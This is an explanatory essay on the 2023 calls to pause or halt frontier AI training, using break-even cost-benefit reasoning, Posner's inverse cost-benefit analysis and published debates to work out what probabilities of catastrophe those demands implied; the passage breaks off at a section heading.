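# What the 2023 calls to pause or halt AI training assumed about probability

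## What the pause letter and the halt call asked for

In March 2023, two public texts called for a stop to training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Training produces an AI model by running very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The pause letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), from a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The halt call was *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a TIME magazine article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It called for a worldwide stop with no end date.

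Both texts proposed giving something up now to avoid a possible disaster. To judge such a proposal, a reader needs some idea of how likely the disaster is and how much a pause or halt would help, but the texts give no numbers for either.

### The pause letter

The institute dated the letter 22 March 2023, but most people first saw it a week later. Mathews (2023) wrote in Fortune on 30 March, in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, that it had come out the day before. The institute had planned a controlled release, but someone shared the embargoed text on social media early, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). GPT-4, the model named in the letter, was OpenAI's newest at the time and had been out for about two weeks.

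The institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several nonprofits in the field. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI trained models, also signed, as did three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to do much of the pausing, do not appear on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

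Signature counts for the pause letter vary by source and date. On 31 March 2023, Reuters reported just over 1,800 in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, while the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) gave more than 30,000. A PDF that the institute created on 5 May shows 27,565. In June, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories' motives by two MIT students, gave a figure of over 50,000. The institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026.

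Vetting probably explains most of the gap. Pranksters added false names in the first days, and the Future of Life Institute then tightened its checks. For its open letters in general, the institute verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each signature. The larger figures would then be counts of all submissions, and the smaller ones only of names that had passed. The total fell from over 30,000 to 27,565 in five weeks, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

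The pause letter's demand covered only the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", not other AI research or products already on the market. The institute addressed it to "all AI labs" and wanted the pause to include "all key actors", which it took to be the very few organisations able to train at that scale.

The pause letter set its threshold at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without giving a unit for measuring power. When asked what the phrase meant, the institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some amount, but it did not name the amount. Outsiders could not have determined the exact threshold because OpenAI had withheld the details of how it built GPT-4, which Akhil pointed out was a departure from normal practice.

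Under the pause letter, the laboratories would first agree among themselves to a "public and verifiable" pause. If they could not do so quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter includes no method for verifying a pause and does not specify which governments should act or under what law.

The institute also set out work for the interval. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing models more accurate, transparent and robust. Developers and policymakers would meanwhile speed up the building of public institutions:

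- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of large pools of computing power
- watermarks that help people tell real material from synthetic
- a system of audits and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- bodies able to cope with economic and political disruption.

Nobody could do all that in half a year. The institute acknowledged in its FAQs that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and said that the pause could help channel the political will for it. The words "at least" in the demand are therefore important, because they make six months a minimum. The letter has no rule for deciding whether to continue the pause after that.

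The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Biologists had stopped certain gene-splicing experiments over safety fears, and at Asilomar they prohibited some and drew up rules for the rest to go ahead. The institute hoped AI would follow roughly the same course. The letter's own footnote gives stricter examples, including human cloning and eugenics, which societies stopped without planning to resume them six months later.

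### The halt call

Yudkowsky led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting a highly capable AI to do what people want. His article appeared on 29 March, the day the letter became widely known, and he wrote it partly to explain why he had not signed.

Yudkowsky respected the people who had signed the letter, among them MIRI's own executive director, Nate Soares, and he thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. But he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". The letter discussed AI with "human-competitive intelligence", while Yudkowsky thought the danger began above that level, with systems smarter than any human. He doubted that anyone could calculate the critical thresholds in advance, and he thought a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

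He also complained that six months was too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". He wrote that he would have backed a plan for survival that needed only a six-month moratorium, but that no such plan existed.

So he went much further and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He considered exempting AI that was trained only on problems in biology and kept well short of talking or planning, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone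 may use to train a system, and to keep lowering the cap. Developers with better algorithms can get a stronger model out of the same computation, so a fixed cap would permit more dangerous systems each year. Like the institute, he gave no figure for the cap.

The halt call makes states responsible for enforcement from the beginning. They would make immediate multinational agreements, track every GPU sold and, as a last resort, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days after TIME published the article, Yudkowsky added that he did not expect governments to adopt this policy and had written it down to describe what survival would require.

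### Two different bets

| | Pause letter | Halt call |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | AI laboratories able to train beyond GPT-4, a very small group | Everyone in every country, including governments and militaries |
| Threshold | "More powerful than GPT-4", with no unit | A falling cap on training computation, with no figure |
| Length | At least six months | Indefinite |
| Enforcement | Agreement among laboratories, then a government moratorium if that fails | International agreement, chip tracking and, at the limit, military force |
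| In the meantime | Safety protocols, audits, new regulators; existing systems stay in use | Large GPU clusters shut down; no programme of work |
| Condition for restarting | Confidence that effects will be positive and risks manageable | None given |

The pause letter and the halt call are different bets, rather than milder and stronger versions of the same one, and a person could reasonably accept one and reject the other.

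Backing the pause means giving up about half a year of progress at the frontier. Everybody keeps GPT-4 and earlier systems, and the institute promised "a long AI summer" in which society would enjoy those systems and adapt to them. When the time is up, people can look at what the laboratories and governments have achieved and either extend the delay or let training resume, so a mistake is fairly easy to correct. But the pause can only bring as much safety as people produce during it, plus whatever momentum it creates for later.

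The halt call asked the world to go without any AI system above the cap until a date that Yudkowsky left open. By his own estimate of how long the safety problem might take, that could be a generation. If he was right about the danger, the halt would give humanity some chance of avoiding extinction, but if he was wrong, the world would lose decades of whatever those systems would have done and might have fought a war to enforce the halt. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate and expects six months of rule-making to help can support the pause and oppose the halt without inconsistency.

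Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's review one year later, that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, that in September 2026 several leading AI executives were voicing support for a coordinated slowdown that had not yet begun.

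### Likelihoods in words

The gravest harm in both texts is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The institute wrote about it almost entirely with verbs of possibility. It said that AI systems "can pose profound risks", that the arrival of advanced AI "could represent a profound change" for all living things, and that nonhuman minds "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In the passage on losing control of civilisation, the institute asked whether people should run the risk but did not indicate how large it was. In the FAQs, it said it assumed that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but allowed that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this".

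Yudkowsky's wording is much stronger. He called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like the conditions of 2023, and "the obvious thing that would happen". Most of these statements assume that somebody builds such a system and that conditions have not changed. Near the end of the article he says more definitely that "everyone will die", though this still depends on people going ahead.

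He was far more tentative about whether the halt would work. He wrote that its adoption would be a miracle, and that if it happened, "there's a chance that maybe Nina will live", referring to a young child. He wanted allied countries to accept "some risk" of nuclear exchange but did not say how much.

Neither text gives a probability of catastrophe with the measure in place to compare with the probability without it, or the chance that laboratories and states would comply. Neither puts a value on the benefits that a stop would delay. The institute did say that such benefits exist and that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI". The only sign of them in Yudkowsky's article is the exemption for biology, which he was ready to abandon.

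### Credence, conditional probability and expected loss

Filling those gaps takes three ideas from probability and decision theory.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Two people may hold different credences on the same evidence. Probabilities about superhuman AI can only be credences, because nobody has a record of past cases to calculate a frequency from.

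A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. A traveller might have a 5 per cent chance of missing a flight on an ordinary day, and a 60 per cent chance if the airport train is not running. In symbols, the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Yudkowsky's main claim is about a conditional probability, P(A|B), where A is the death of everyone and B is the building of a superhuman AI under present conditions. It is easily mistaken for a plain forecast that everyone will die, which would also require P(B), the chance that somebody builds such an AI under those conditions. With invented figures, if P(A|B) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.5, the probability of extinction by that route is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

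Expected loss is the average loss from a risk, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A 2 per cent chance of losing a £500 phone is an expected loss of £10, so someone who cares only about average loss should pay no more than about £10 to insure it. Likewise, a 1 per cent chance that eight billion people die is an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting anyone not yet born.

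## How a demand can imply a probability it does not state

Someone who calls for a precaution and thinks it is worth its drawbacks must believe that it lowers the risk by at least a certain amount. Anyone who puts a value on the drawbacks and on the disaster can calculate that amount, even if the person never gave a number. The same method gives the amount by which the measures in the pause letter and the halt call would each have had to lower the risk to be worthwhile.

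### Cost divided by loss

Call the loss from a catastrophe L. Its probability is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it, and the measure costs C. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p₀L. Taking the measure has an expected loss of p₁L, plus the cost C, which society pays whatever happens. The measure is the better choice when

p₁L + C < p₀L, which is the same as (p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The difference p₀ − p₁ is the risk reduction. Dividing both sides by L gives the smallest reduction that justifies the measure:

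break-even reduction = C / L.

Suppose a dam failure would cost a town £100 million. To repair the dam, the town would have to close its power station for a month and lose £1 million of electricity. The repairs would break even if they lowered the chance of failure by one percentage point. If they cut it from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls by £2 million and the town should go ahead. If they cut it only to 2.5 per cent, the expected loss falls by £500,000, which is less than the £1 million cost, so the town should not.

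A councillor who votes for the repairs because they seem worth the money must believe that they cut the risk by at least one point, even if nobody on the town council mentions a probability. For the pause letter, C is mainly the value of about half a year of forgone progress at the frontier. For the halt call, C covers a much longer delay and also the danger of a war to enforce the halt.

### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

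Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, used a similar inference in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Cost-benefit analysis normally uses the probability of a disaster to work out how much to spend on preventing it. In what he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis", Posner divided the amount a government already spends by the loss the disaster would cause, and took the result as the probability implied by the spending.

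His best-known example is a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans, which he described in a talk covered in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* Posner valued the deaths at $700 trillion, or $7 million a life, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing that spending by the total loss gives an implied annual probability of 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, though he did not say how much higher, and concluded that the government was spending too little.

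The result depends heavily on which spending is counted. Reason objected that Posner had left out intelligence work, military operations and the biotechnology that would help fight an outbreak, and guessed that a full count would imply odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That guess requires total spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which seems high, but the objection is right in principle. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) found the same weakness in Posner's treatment of abrupt climate change. Posner counted about $2 billion a year for climate science but omitted about $3 billion for technology. He also made an arithmetic error that turned 1 in 39,000 into 1 in 388,000. After correcting both and moving the disaster a few decades into the future, Parson got about 1 in 10,000 a year, and thought that existing spending might be about right.

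Parson also objected that Posner compared total amounts when he should have asked what a little more spending would achieve. Posner's ratio is the same however much the spending would reduce the risk. If no available measure can lower a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a small sum would remove the risk, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

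Parson made the point precisely with a simple model. Let E be spending, and let the probability fall as spending rises according to P = kE⁻ᵃ, where k and a are constants. The exponent a measures how well spending works: 1 per cent more spending lowers the probability by about a per cent. A government that wants to minimise spending plus expected loss, E + PL, should spend until

E / L = a × P.

Posner's ratio E/L therefore equals the probability only if a is 1. If a is 0.1, a government that spends $2 billion a year to guard against a $1 quadrillion loss could believe the attack has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year, ten times Posner's figure, and still be spending the right amount.

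Parson accepted that Posner wanted only rough comparisons between numbers that were far apart, and agreed that all four risks in the book deserved more effort. But he thought the method gave no guidance on "how much more or more of what". For bioterrorism, he guessed that the probability was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, at least 50 times what Posner's calculation implied.

The break-even formula avoids the first problem because it compares the cost of a particular measure with the reduction in risk that measure brings. It does not compare the measure with alternatives. A pause might be better than doing nothing but worse than, say, a large programme of safety research at the same cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) point out in *Averting Catastrophes* that when a society faces several possible disasters at once, averting all of them may not be worth the cost, even if averting each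 one on its own would be.

Costs and probabilities must also cover the same period. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century on average. The yearly cost of protection should be compared with the average of 2,500 deaths a year, not with the full toll. The cost of a pause is incurred once, so its supporters may count the reduction in risk over all the years it affects, which can make a large difference. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) cites an official estimate of 0.33 per cent a year for the risk of a flood in New Orleans, which adds up to almost 10 per cent over thirty years.

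### What a supporter has to believe

A demand implies only a lower bound on the risk reduction. The councillor who votes for the dam repairs may think they cut the risk by one point or by twenty, and would vote the same way in either case. Posner could get a single figure from a budget only because he assumed that the government had chosen the right amount and would refuse to pay more. The signatories of the pause letter asked for "at least" six months, so they did not rule out a longer pause.

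The bound also applies to the reduction, and says less about the catastrophe itself. A measure cannot remove more risk than there is, so the probability of catastrophe must be at least as large as the reduction. Usually it must be much larger, because few measures remove a risk completely. If a measure removes a fraction f of the risk, the probability of catastrophe has to be at least

C / (f × L).

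If the dam repairs would prevent only one failure in five, the councillor must think that the chance of failure is at least 5 per cent. Likewise, the less effective someone expects a pause to be, the higher the probability of catastrophe they must assume to support it.

A bound can be calculated only after someone chooses a value for the loss. According to Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, Posner acknowledged that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary. For human extinction, Posner used $600 trillion. He took six billion deaths, doubled them to account for future lives, and priced each at only $50,000, because he thought people value their lives about a hundred times less when the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for this discount persuasive and calculated that conventional values would multiply the total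 by 40 to 100. A measure that costs $6 trillion would break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by one percentage point on Posner's figure, or by 0.01 to 0.025 points on the conventional ones.

Some people put the loss higher still, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley warn that governments following this reasoning would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They argue that the lives of people alive now are reason enough for governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes.

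If the loss has no upper limit, any reduction in its probability would justify any cost, so the break-even reduction falls to zero and the inference gives no information. The economist William Nordhaus made this objection to his colleague Martin Weitzman's work on extreme climate change. According to Econlib's account of the criticism, Weitzman's theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. That price makes sense only if the strike would cost at least a trillion trillion dollars.

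### What an opponent has to believe

Opposing a measure also implies a probability. Someone who rejects a pause because it is not worth the cost must think that it would reduce the risk by less than C/L. A supporter who agrees with them about the cost and the loss must think the reduction is at least that large.

We can infer little from the ceiling about how dangerous an opponent thinks AI is. A councillor could believe that the dam has a 30 per cent chance of failing and still vote against the repairs if they would not help. An opponent of the pause could likewise fear catastrophe but expect the laboratories to waste the six months. Others may think a pause would increase the danger, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up. For them the risk reduction is negative, and they would oppose a pause even if it had no other drawbacks.

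People who did not sign also did not necessarily oppose the measure. Yudkowsky did not sign, although he preferred a six-month pause to none. The ceiling on the implied probability applies only to people who considered the measure and judged that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

A few people have volunteered a limit on the risk they would accept. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, mentions the "Faust parameter" of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI. It is the largest risk of an existential catastrophe that he would accept. This acceptable-risk cutoff concerns the total danger of going ahead, whereas the break-even reduction concerns what one measure would change. Most people who favour going ahead give neither figure.

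### Deciding without probabilities

Many people do not choose by comparing expected losses. Some follow a worst-case rule and choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone who follows this rule could support a pause because training might end in extinction, without any view on how likely that is.

The rule is hard to apply when every option has a terrible worst case. The call to halt training accepted some risk of nuclear war, and a pause might delay an AI system that would have prevented a pandemic. Dismissing such cases as too far-fetched requires at least a rough judgement of probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

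Other people reason from rights. They may hold that a company has no right to expose everyone on Earth to a risk of death without their consent, whatever the benefits. The pause letter includes some of this reasoning. It objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, and its standard of safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, not cost-benefit analysis. But a right against all risk would forbid driving, so anyone who wants to stop frontier training and still allow driving needs a way to decide which risks are too large. That decision also involves probability, though the threshold may not depend on C/L.

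Posner's critics made a version of this argument in the 2000s. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a hostile review of his book that said people can settle differences in risk perception only through political negotiation, and accused him of preferring rule by experts. Parson thought that some of Posner's examples, such as whether to run a particle collider with a minute theoretical chance of destroying the Earth, depended on what kind of society people want. Small changes to the assumed benefits or probability reversed the answer about the collider, and Parson expected people to decide on other grounds, such as prudence or the value of knowledge, and to construct the numbers afterwards.

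This limits what the inference can show about a signatory's beliefs. If a signatory was following a rule about consent, it would be wrong to report that they secretly believed in a two-point risk reduction. The implied probability is the one needed for the policy to do more good than harm. It is still useful for describing the policy, because the harm falls on people who may not share the signatory's rule and who can reasonably ask how much safety they would get in return.

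A signature may also be expressive: people may sign an open letter to show that they are worried or to get the subject into the news. Interviews with early signatories give some evidence about their motives. Signing takes a minute, and one name among tens of thousands will hardly ever decide whether laboratories stop training. Unlike a government that spends $2 billion, a signatory gives up almost nothing. So although the demand implies a break-even reduction, one can attribute that reduction to a particular signatory only if that person also argued that the pause's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Yudkowsky's article is partly expressive too, as he did not expect governments to adopt the halt. But he argued at length that states should accept its drawbacks, which commits him to a minimum reduction.

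### Cowen, Alexander and the argument from unpredictability

In the same week of March 2023, two well-known bloggers disagreed about whether anyone could say anything useful about the probability of AI catastrophe. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, started the argument on 27 March, just before the pause letter became widely known, with a Marginal Revolution post titled *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). In it he discussed the general question of whether to halt or slow AI.

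Cowen argued that when the printing press appeared, nobody foresaw what it would lead to, including the scientific revolution and, less directly, the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thought AI was equally unpredictable and recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as quite unlikely. He also suspected that long discussion makes people too gloomy, because destruction is easy to describe but the many adjustments that allow a society to cope are hard to imagine in advance.

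Cowen then argued for going ahead with AI development. He thought the stability Americans had enjoyed for decades was ending anyway, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He also argued that AI offered immense benefits and might help with other existential risks, and that China might take the lead if the United States waited. He saw no prospect of international cooperation. He still supported alignment research and had funded some of it.

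Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as moving from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine", and tried three ways to make that inference valid.

The first argument was that few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the base rate (how often such events happen) is very low. Alexander answered that the rate depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a figure near 0 per cent. But he wrote that each time a more intelligent human species arose, it wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a figure near 100 per cent.

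The second was that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade or religious converts, does not reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1 per cent, because the items are not equally likely. The third was that an unproved danger counts as zero, a rule he thought had misled doctors early in the Covid-19 pandemic. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent and asked what number Cowen meant by calling the risk a "distant possibility".

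Alexander was right that ignorance alone cannot support a low probability, but his alternative has the same flaw he had found in the list of a hundred futures. He wrote that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That works for "are bloxors greeblic?", a question about nonsense words with two possible answers, but the probability changes if someone divides the possibilities into three.

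In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's reply a "gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored the argument about China and his critical point that "this is all happening anyway", and had not considered Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The pause letter was out by then, and Cowen criticised its signatories as too narrow a group and asked where the historians were, though at least one, Harari, had signed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records that Alexander answered again.

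The break-even formula helps to separate the two arguments in Cowen's post. His argument from unpredictability concerns p₀, the probability of catastrophe if development continues. His argument that "this is all happening anyway" concerns how much a pause would lower that probability, the difference between p₀ and p₁, since a pause that nobody follows reduces no risk. Alexander's reply weakens the first argument but barely affects the second, because an opponent could accept his figure of 33 per cent and still reject a pause on the grounds that development would continue anyway.

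But the second argument rests on forecasts too. Cowen was confident that Washington would not ban the technology, that export controls would not change China's medium-term course, and that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. He allowed that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly, so a view about Washington in 2023 is consistent with his agnosticism. The claim about benefits is harder to reconcile with it. The discussion of a LessWrong post, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, includes a more charitable reading, that modern civilisation depends on taking an optimistic view of this kind of uncertainty and letting people act. That would be a default rule for cases where no one can predict, comparable to the worst-case rule but optimistic, and it needs its own defence.

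### When the numbers are unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that one can give probabilities to unique events. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction through AI. An insurer can use records of past accidents, and an astronomer can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters of extinction through AI have no comparable past cases and no trustworthy theory, so they can rely only on personal judgement.

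They support this with a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent.

A good record on other questions would not show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. To tell them apart with 95 per cent confidence, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to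 enter the field and to take up forecasting.

Posner himself seems to have been drawn to this objection. Crooted Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) criticises him for abandoning his own method when a reader told him that cars were more dangerous than terrorists. Posner replied by asking how anyone could know that.

If the forecasts are as weak as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a government cannot use them to decide whether a pause is worth it. But it can calculate the break-even reduction from the cost and the loss, without a forecast, and anybody can compare the result with their own beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure has to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points to break even. Someone who accepts the experts' median of 3 per cent could support it if it removed about one-thirtieth of the risk. Someone who accepts the forecasters' 0.38 per cent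 would need it to remove about a quarter. They would still disagree about the probability of extinction, but each would know how large a reduction they had to show.

Precision matters only near the threshold. Shulman and Thornley make this point about catastrophe policy in general, noting that it is often enough for a risk to exceed "some low value". If every defensible estimate of the reduction in risk is above the break-even point, or every one is below it, the differences among them do not affect the decision. Unreliable estimates are a serious problem when they fall on both sides of that point, which is quite possible for a pause, since people disagree even about whether it would reduce the risk.

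Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments cannot legitimately restrict what people do because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so only those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities. This is a reasonable principle for the use of state power, but it does not excuse opponents from defending their own probabilities, because going ahead without restrictions also exposes people to a risk that they may reasonably reject.

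The two authors do take a position on the odds when they write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of existential catastrophe. They promise to argue for this later. If they are right, the risk reduction from such policies is probably negative. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, the same newsletter under its earlier name, asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts in this area are so poor. He also did not think the uncertainty favoured restriction.

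Another reader of the essay pointed out that a policy needs an estimate of what it would change, which a single probability of doom does not provide. With an asteroid, one can first ask what happens if people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work to make their systems controllable so that they will sell. This makes p₀ hard to define, because an estimate has to specify how much safety work the laboratories would do without a pause before anyone can say how much a pause would add. The reader went further and thought it made probabilities useless here.

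## How likely a catastrophe the pause letter and its signatories assumed

The pause letter covers several harms besides catastrophe, and a supporter could back a pause because of any one of them. The Future of Life Institute described some of these harms as certain and others as only possible, and the signatories disagreed widely about which ones mattered.

### "Can", "might" and "will"

The pause letter begins with the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The word "can" makes this a claim about what is possible, which would be true whether the probability of disaster were 50 per cent or one in a million.

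In support, the Future of Life Institute cited twelve works on very different dangers. They include a study of how language models might affect the labour market, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. That paper's authors were not worried about AI becoming too powerful. The list does not show which risk the institute thought likely.

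The four questions that follow each begin "Should we" and concern letting machines flood information channels with propaganda, automating away all jobs, developing minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risking the loss of control of civilisation. They state no probabilities, but they presuppose that the outcomes are possible enough to need a decision. The institute hedged only the last two, with "might eventually" and "risk", and wrote about propaganda and job loss as if going ahead with AI development meant choosing them.

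The pause letter's firmest wording comes near the end, where it calls for new institutions, including some to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". The institute was therefore certain that AI would cause disruption, but it took no firm position on catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio, whom the institute consulted on the draft, made a similar distinction soon after signing, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He answered the charge of alarmism by saying that no expert could be absolutely certain that such tools would never have catastrophic uses. That is a very weak claim, since any doubt makes it true. But he called harm from people who misuse the systems, or who do not understand what they are doing with them, "very dangerous" and "likely".

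### A different threshold for each harm

A pause breaks even if it reduces the probability of a harm by the cost of the pause divided by the loss the harm would cause, so the larger the harm, the smaller the reduction needed to justify a pause. The institute put no value on any of the harms, so the figures below are invented. They give each loss as a multiple of the pause's cost.

| Harm | Loss ÷ cost of the pause | Break-even reduction | Probability needed if a pause removes a tenth of the risk |
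|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of propaganda | 5 | 20 points | 200 per cent, which is impossible |
| Mass job loss | 50 | 2 points | 20 per cent |
| Catastrophe | 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.1 per cent |

With these figures, someone concerned only about propaganda could not justify a pause that removed a tenth of the risk, even if they were certain that a flood of propaganda was coming. Someone concerned only about jobs would have to believe that mass job loss was at least 20 per cent likely, while for catastrophe a chance of one in a thousand would be enough.

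Replacement and loss of control share a row because both count as catastrophe, but one could happen without the other. People might lose control of their institutions to AI systems and still live in comfort. Anyone who considers that a smaller loss than extinction would need a higher probability of it to support a pause. Replacement, as the institute described it, takes four steps, and all four together can't be more likely than the least likely one, so a person may be nearly sure that machines will "outsmart" us and still doubt that they will "replace" us.

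A pause has one cost, however many harms it reduces, so a supporter can add the gains together. The pause is worthwhile when

Δp₁L₁ + Δp₂L₂ + Δp₃L₃ > C,

where each Δp is the reduction in the probability of one harm and each L is the loss from that harm. Suppose a pause lowers the probability of the propaganda flood by 8 points, of mass job loss by 1 point and of catastrophe by 0.002 points. With the losses in the table, the gains are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 times the cost. None of them would pay for the pause alone, but together they come to 1.1 times the cost.

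Robert O'Callahan, a programmer at Google, signed the letter but doubted that doom was guaranteed. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, O'Callahan (2023) explained that he thought the possibility of extinction was a good enough reason for the pause, and that social and economic problems such as mass unemployment, taken together, were also sufficient. By his own account, he would therefore have had reason to slow AI down even if he had put the chance of extinction at zero.

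O'Callahan's argument about jobs also suggests how a pause might help with disruption that "will" happen. He worried that AI abilities were growing faster than people could learn new skills. Even if a pause could not make the disruption less likely, the extra time might make the loss smaller. The gain would then be the probability of the disruption multiplied by the reduction in the loss.

In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger TheZvi was glad that the letter existed but complained that it combined two problems, job loss and extinction, that need very different solutions. He was confident that the institute had combined them on purpose, because pausing training was the only readily available step that would help prepare for dealing with either. He feared extinction more than job loss, but he thought the next generation of models was unlikely to pose an existential threat.

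### The argument about who decides

Straight after the four questions, the institute wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The argument is that people whom the public can remove should make the decisions that affect everybody, and the public cannot remove the head of an AI company. Someone who thinks extinction impossible could still accept this argument, because it doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

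Several signatories seem to have cared more about corporate power than about extinction. According to Struckman and Kupiec, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market". Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, told them that a handful of companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. Bengio feared that concentrated power would damage democracy, global security and competitive markets.

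The democratic argument assumes that training a successor to GPT-4 has a real chance of unusually large effects, since nobody wants to vote on the thousands of other choices software companies make. It is also an argument for changing who decides, which is different from pausing. An elected government could take over the decision and tell the laboratories to continue. The institute's preferred route, an agreement among the laboratories, would have left the same unelected leaders in charge during the pause. The democratic argument therefore supports a pause only if governments would use the time to take control.

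Opponents can use the principle too. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* valued people alive now above future generations and thought many others did as well. The reader wanted democratic votes, preferably worldwide, before anyone acted on longtermist values, which give great weight to people not yet born.

### What early signatories told two students

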